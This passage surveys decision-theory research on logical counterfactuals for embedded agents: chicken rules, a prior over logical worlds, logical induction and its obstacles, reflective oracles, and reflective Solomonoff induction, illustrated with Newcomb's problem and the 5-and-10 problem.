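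Benson-Tilsen describes an agent of this kind that has a probability distribution over complete theories of the world. The agent can't condition on an action that has probability 0, because that would require dividing by 0. A possible remedy is a chicken rule, which makes the agent take any action to which it assigns probability 0. Benson-Tilsen warns that this might not work in a framework by Christiano, Yudkowsky and others, in which a distribution can assign probabilities to statements about itself. The rule might only force the action to have an infinitesimal probability, which is greater than 0 but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. Such a probability is still 0 when rounded to the nearest real number, so the agent still can't divide by it.

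### Small random deviations

We could instead keep every probability above 0 with small random deviations, which a reader suggested in place of the chicken rule in the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The reader proposed using them only in calculations, so nobody would have to build an agent that randomizes. The calculation assumes that each call to A has a small probability of going to a different program, which chooses at random.

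Suppose that in Newcomb's problem this makes each call return its unusual answer 1% of the time. We can then calculate the expected payoff of each action, given what the agent's body does:

| Usual choice | Random deviations | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| two-boxing | independent | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| one-boxing | independent | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| either | shared | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

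With independent deviations, two-boxing looks $1,000 better whatever the agent usually does, so an agent that uses these estimates will two-box.

In the comments on the spurious proof example, cousin_it objected that sharing the random choice amounts to telling the agent where its copies are, and finding them was part of the problem. If the copies deviate independently, the agent learns what happens when one copy malfunctions, but it still has to work out what would happen if the algorithm itself returned something else.

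Another commenter replied that every physical agent has some independent randomness, so any theory that can't handle it is of little use. cousin_it answered that agents based on proofs can handle random worlds. He objected only to relying on the randomness to eliminate spurious proofs.

### A prior over logical worlds

In August 2012, Fallenstein proposed an agent that is uncertain about logic but that an ordinary computer could run, given an impractically long time. A "logical world" assigns true or false to every sentence of arithmetic up to some enormous length. Fallenstein excludes every world that one of the first n theorems of PA refutes, where n is far larger than that length, and gives the remaining worlds equal probability.

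For example, suppose there were only two sentences, P and Q, and PA quickly proved P → Q. There would be four worlds, and this theorem would exclude the one where P is true and Q is false. Each of the other three would have probability 1/3. P would have probability 1/3 and Q 2/3, but Q would be certain given P.

The agent considers whole policies, as in UDT1.1. If any policy has probability 0, the agent follows it at once. Otherwise, it calculates the expected utility of each policy and follows the best one.

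If PA is sound, the agent never uses the chicken rule. The world that marks every sentence correctly is never ruled out, because no theorem of PA contradicts it. If the agent followed a policy because it had probability 0, that world would mark "the agent follows this policy" as true, so the policy would have a probability above 0, a contradiction. Therefore, every policy has a positive probability, and the agent can calculate all the expected utilities.

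The agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. The two natural implications are among PA's early theorems, so they hold in every surviving world. The agent therefore gets $1,000,000 in every surviving world where it one-boxes and $1,000 in every surviving world where it two-boxes. It can also choose when PA has no proof, of any length, of what an action pays, whereas the oracle agent gives up in that case.

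The calculation now has two arbitrary limits instead of one, on the length of the sentences and on the number of theorems. The second limit matters because PA can eventually prove what the agent does by simulating it. If we built the agent and then kept raising n in the calculation, the probabilities of all but one policy would fall to 0.

Fallenstein acknowledged that there was also no good reason to give the worlds equal probability. Slepnev asked whether the probabilities converge as the limits grow. They do if n increases while the sentence length stays fixed, but Fallenstein didn't know what happens if we then let the sentences get longer. A commenter suggested that, instead of equal weights, worlds where long statements of the form "P or Q or R" are true should get more probability, since such statements are easier to satisfy.

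Another commenter complained that the proposal avoided the hard part, reconciling probabilities from short proofs with certainties from long ones. Fallenstein replied that the aim was only to define what maximising expected utility under logical uncertainty could mean. With a better prior, the same logical worlds might also represent a counterfactual mugging over a digit of π.

### Logical induction

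Four years later, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave a more developed account of logical uncertainty. It showed that logical induction, the betting market from Demski's troll bridge example, is computable and that its probabilities improve over time. The algorithm assigns probabilities to every statement in a formal language, including open conjectures and statements about the outputs of long calculations or its own probabilities. It can therefore be uncertain about an agent's action even when PA could eventually prove what the agent does. This supplies much of what Dai wanted from a "mathematical intuition subroutine", but it doesn't specify how to evaluate actions that the agent won't take.

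Garrabrant set out two obstacles in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017). In the first, the agent faces the 5-and-10 problem repeatedly and chooses by comparing its expected utility given each action. Suppose one trader in the market that sets the probabilities starts with most of the money. This trader bets that the ten will be worthless if the agent takes it, so the agent takes the five. The bet was conditional on taking the ten, so the market cancels it and returns the money. The trader can do this every time without losing anything.

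This is a spurious counterfactual in the form of a bet. Slepnev remarked that agents with a halting oracle don't have this problem, so the approximation might be the cause. Eisenstat replied that we could fix this example by requiring the market to respect simple logic and to give probability 1 to anything already proved. But logical induction was meant to handle problems where the agent can't prove the payoffs in time and has to learn from experience.

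Another possible fix is exploration, in which the agent takes any action to which it assigns a probability below a small number ε. This is the chicken rule with a threshold, and it makes the agent learn that the ten is better. The oracle agent would take an action only if S ruled it out, which never happens if S is sound. But the exploring agent sometimes has to take actions it considers improbable, which could be disastrous if one of them is dangerous.

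Exploration can also lead the agent to learn the worse action. Suppose the agent receives the amount it takes, plus 100 times the market's probability that it takes the five. An agent that reliably takes the five gets about 105, and one that reliably takes the ten gets about 10. But the agent can look up the market's probability before it acts, and whatever that probability is, taking the ten gets it 5 more than taking the five, so it learns to take the ten almost every time. If the bonus depended on the action itself instead of the market's probability, the agent would see that taking the five yields 105 and take it.

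Something similar happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of equal power that tries to imitate the agent. The opponent can't predict when the agent will explore, so the agent gets a high reward when it explores by defecting against a cooperating opponent. The agent learns to defect, and the opponent learns to expect it.

The second obstacle is a form of counterfactual mugging. The agent knows a bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, that is hidden from a powerful predictor. The agent receives the amount it takes, either five or ten. If the bit is 1, it also receives 100 times the predictor's probability that it would have taken the five if the bit had been 0. The best policy is to take the five when the bit is 0 and the ten when it is 1, which averages (5 + 110)/2 = 57.5. The agent based on logical induction takes the ten in both cases and averages 10, because it has nothing to gain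 from the prediction when the bit is 0, and when the bit is 1 it can't change what it would have done if the bit had been 0.

Garrabrant compares this to keeping a secret. People may refuse to answer questions about a secret even when they don't know it, so that refusing doesn't reveal whether they do. An ordinary Bayesian agent could solve the problem by choosing a policy from the point of view of its prior. The probabilities in logical induction don't come from Bayesian updates to a fixed prior, so there is no obvious earlier point of view to return to.

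### Reflective oracles

A halting oracle can't answer every question about programs that call it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that can answer questions about such programs by sometimes answering at random. The agent asks whether the probability that a program M returns 1 is greater than p, where M may call the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

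A program can query an oracle about whether it will return 1 with a probability of more than one half, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program returns 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and both answers are allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle exists that answers all such questions consistently.

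To use it, an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, needs a program W(a) that returns the outcome of each action a. In one example, action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15. Give these outcomes utilities of 1 and 0.75. The agent writes a program that returns 1 with this probability:

(0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375

It then checks whether the probability is more than one half. It isn't, so the agent takes action 0. In general, the probability is more than one half exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility.

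This method still works when W contains other agents that reason in the same way. Each agent asks the oracle one question instead of running the other agents' code, so there is no infinite loop. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the oracle's random answers lead each player to choose heads half the time. In general, the agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

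Reflective oracles therefore solve the problem of mutual prediction, but they don't define what "if I did otherwise" means. These agents follow causal decision theory, and somebody has to supply W. In Newcomb's problem, the agent one-boxes if W replaces both calls to the agent with a, and two-boxes if W replaces only the call made by its body. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's version of W holds the other player's choice fixed, so even two exact copies defect and get 1 each, whereas Slepnev's oracle agents get 2 each.

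### Learning about a world that contains the learner

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to study agents that learn. It addresses a problem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. A Bayesian player can learn to predict the other players only if its prior gives some weight to their actual strategies. But the others are learning too, so their strategies may be more complicated than any in that prior.

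The solution is to consider every strategy that a program can carry out with one particular reflective oracle. This class contains all the computable strategies and the best responses of Bayesian players who expect the others to use strategies from the class. The players can therefore reason about each other's strategies without an infinite regress. Even if they don't know the rules of the game, some strategies in the class come as close as we like to a Nash equilibrium over time. These strategies use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true.

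The construction is "limit-computable" but not computable, which means a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but nobody can tell when it has settled. All the players also have to share one oracle. A game can have many equilibria, and there can be a different reflective oracle for each, so sharing an oracle provides some of the coordination that players would otherwise have to achieve themselves.

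An *embedded* agent is part of the world it models, so its model has to include the agent itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that some universal predictors can do this, again with a suitable oracle. A Bayesian agent that uses such a predictor can give positive probability to a universe that contains the agent.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, asks what such a predictor can learn when it understands only part of its world. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence by considering every program that might generate it and giving more weight to shorter programs. The best predictor for a class of programs is usually too complex to belong to that class. Adding an ordinary oracle doesn't help, because the best predictor for programs with that oracle is again too complex to belong to their class. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor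 for a class does belong to it, so other hypotheses in the class can use its forecasts.

Suppose every even-numbered bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, and the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn even this pattern. Kusum shows that the reflective predictor learns it:

1. Construct a hypothesis that copies the predictor's own forecasts for the odd bits and is certain that each even bit repeats the one before.
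2. This hypothesis is computable from the predictor's forecasts, so it belongs to the class.
3. The predictor can do worse than any hypothesis in its class by only a limited total amount, measured by adding up −log(probability given to the actual bit). The limit depends on the length of the program that describes the hypothesis.
4. The two make the same forecasts for the odd bits, so the whole difference comes from the even bits. The predictor's total loss on the even bits is therefore finite.
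5. An infinite series of losses can have a finite total only if the losses shrink towards 0. The predictor's probability for the correct even bit therefore approaches 1.

An agent could use a predictor like this to learn how its payoffs depend on its actions without understanding everything else in the world. But the guarantee covers only losses along the sequence that actually occurs. If the agent never takes the ten, a wrong forecast of the payoff from taking it adds nothing to the predictor's loss, just as the trader in Garrabrant's example never loses the conditional bet.
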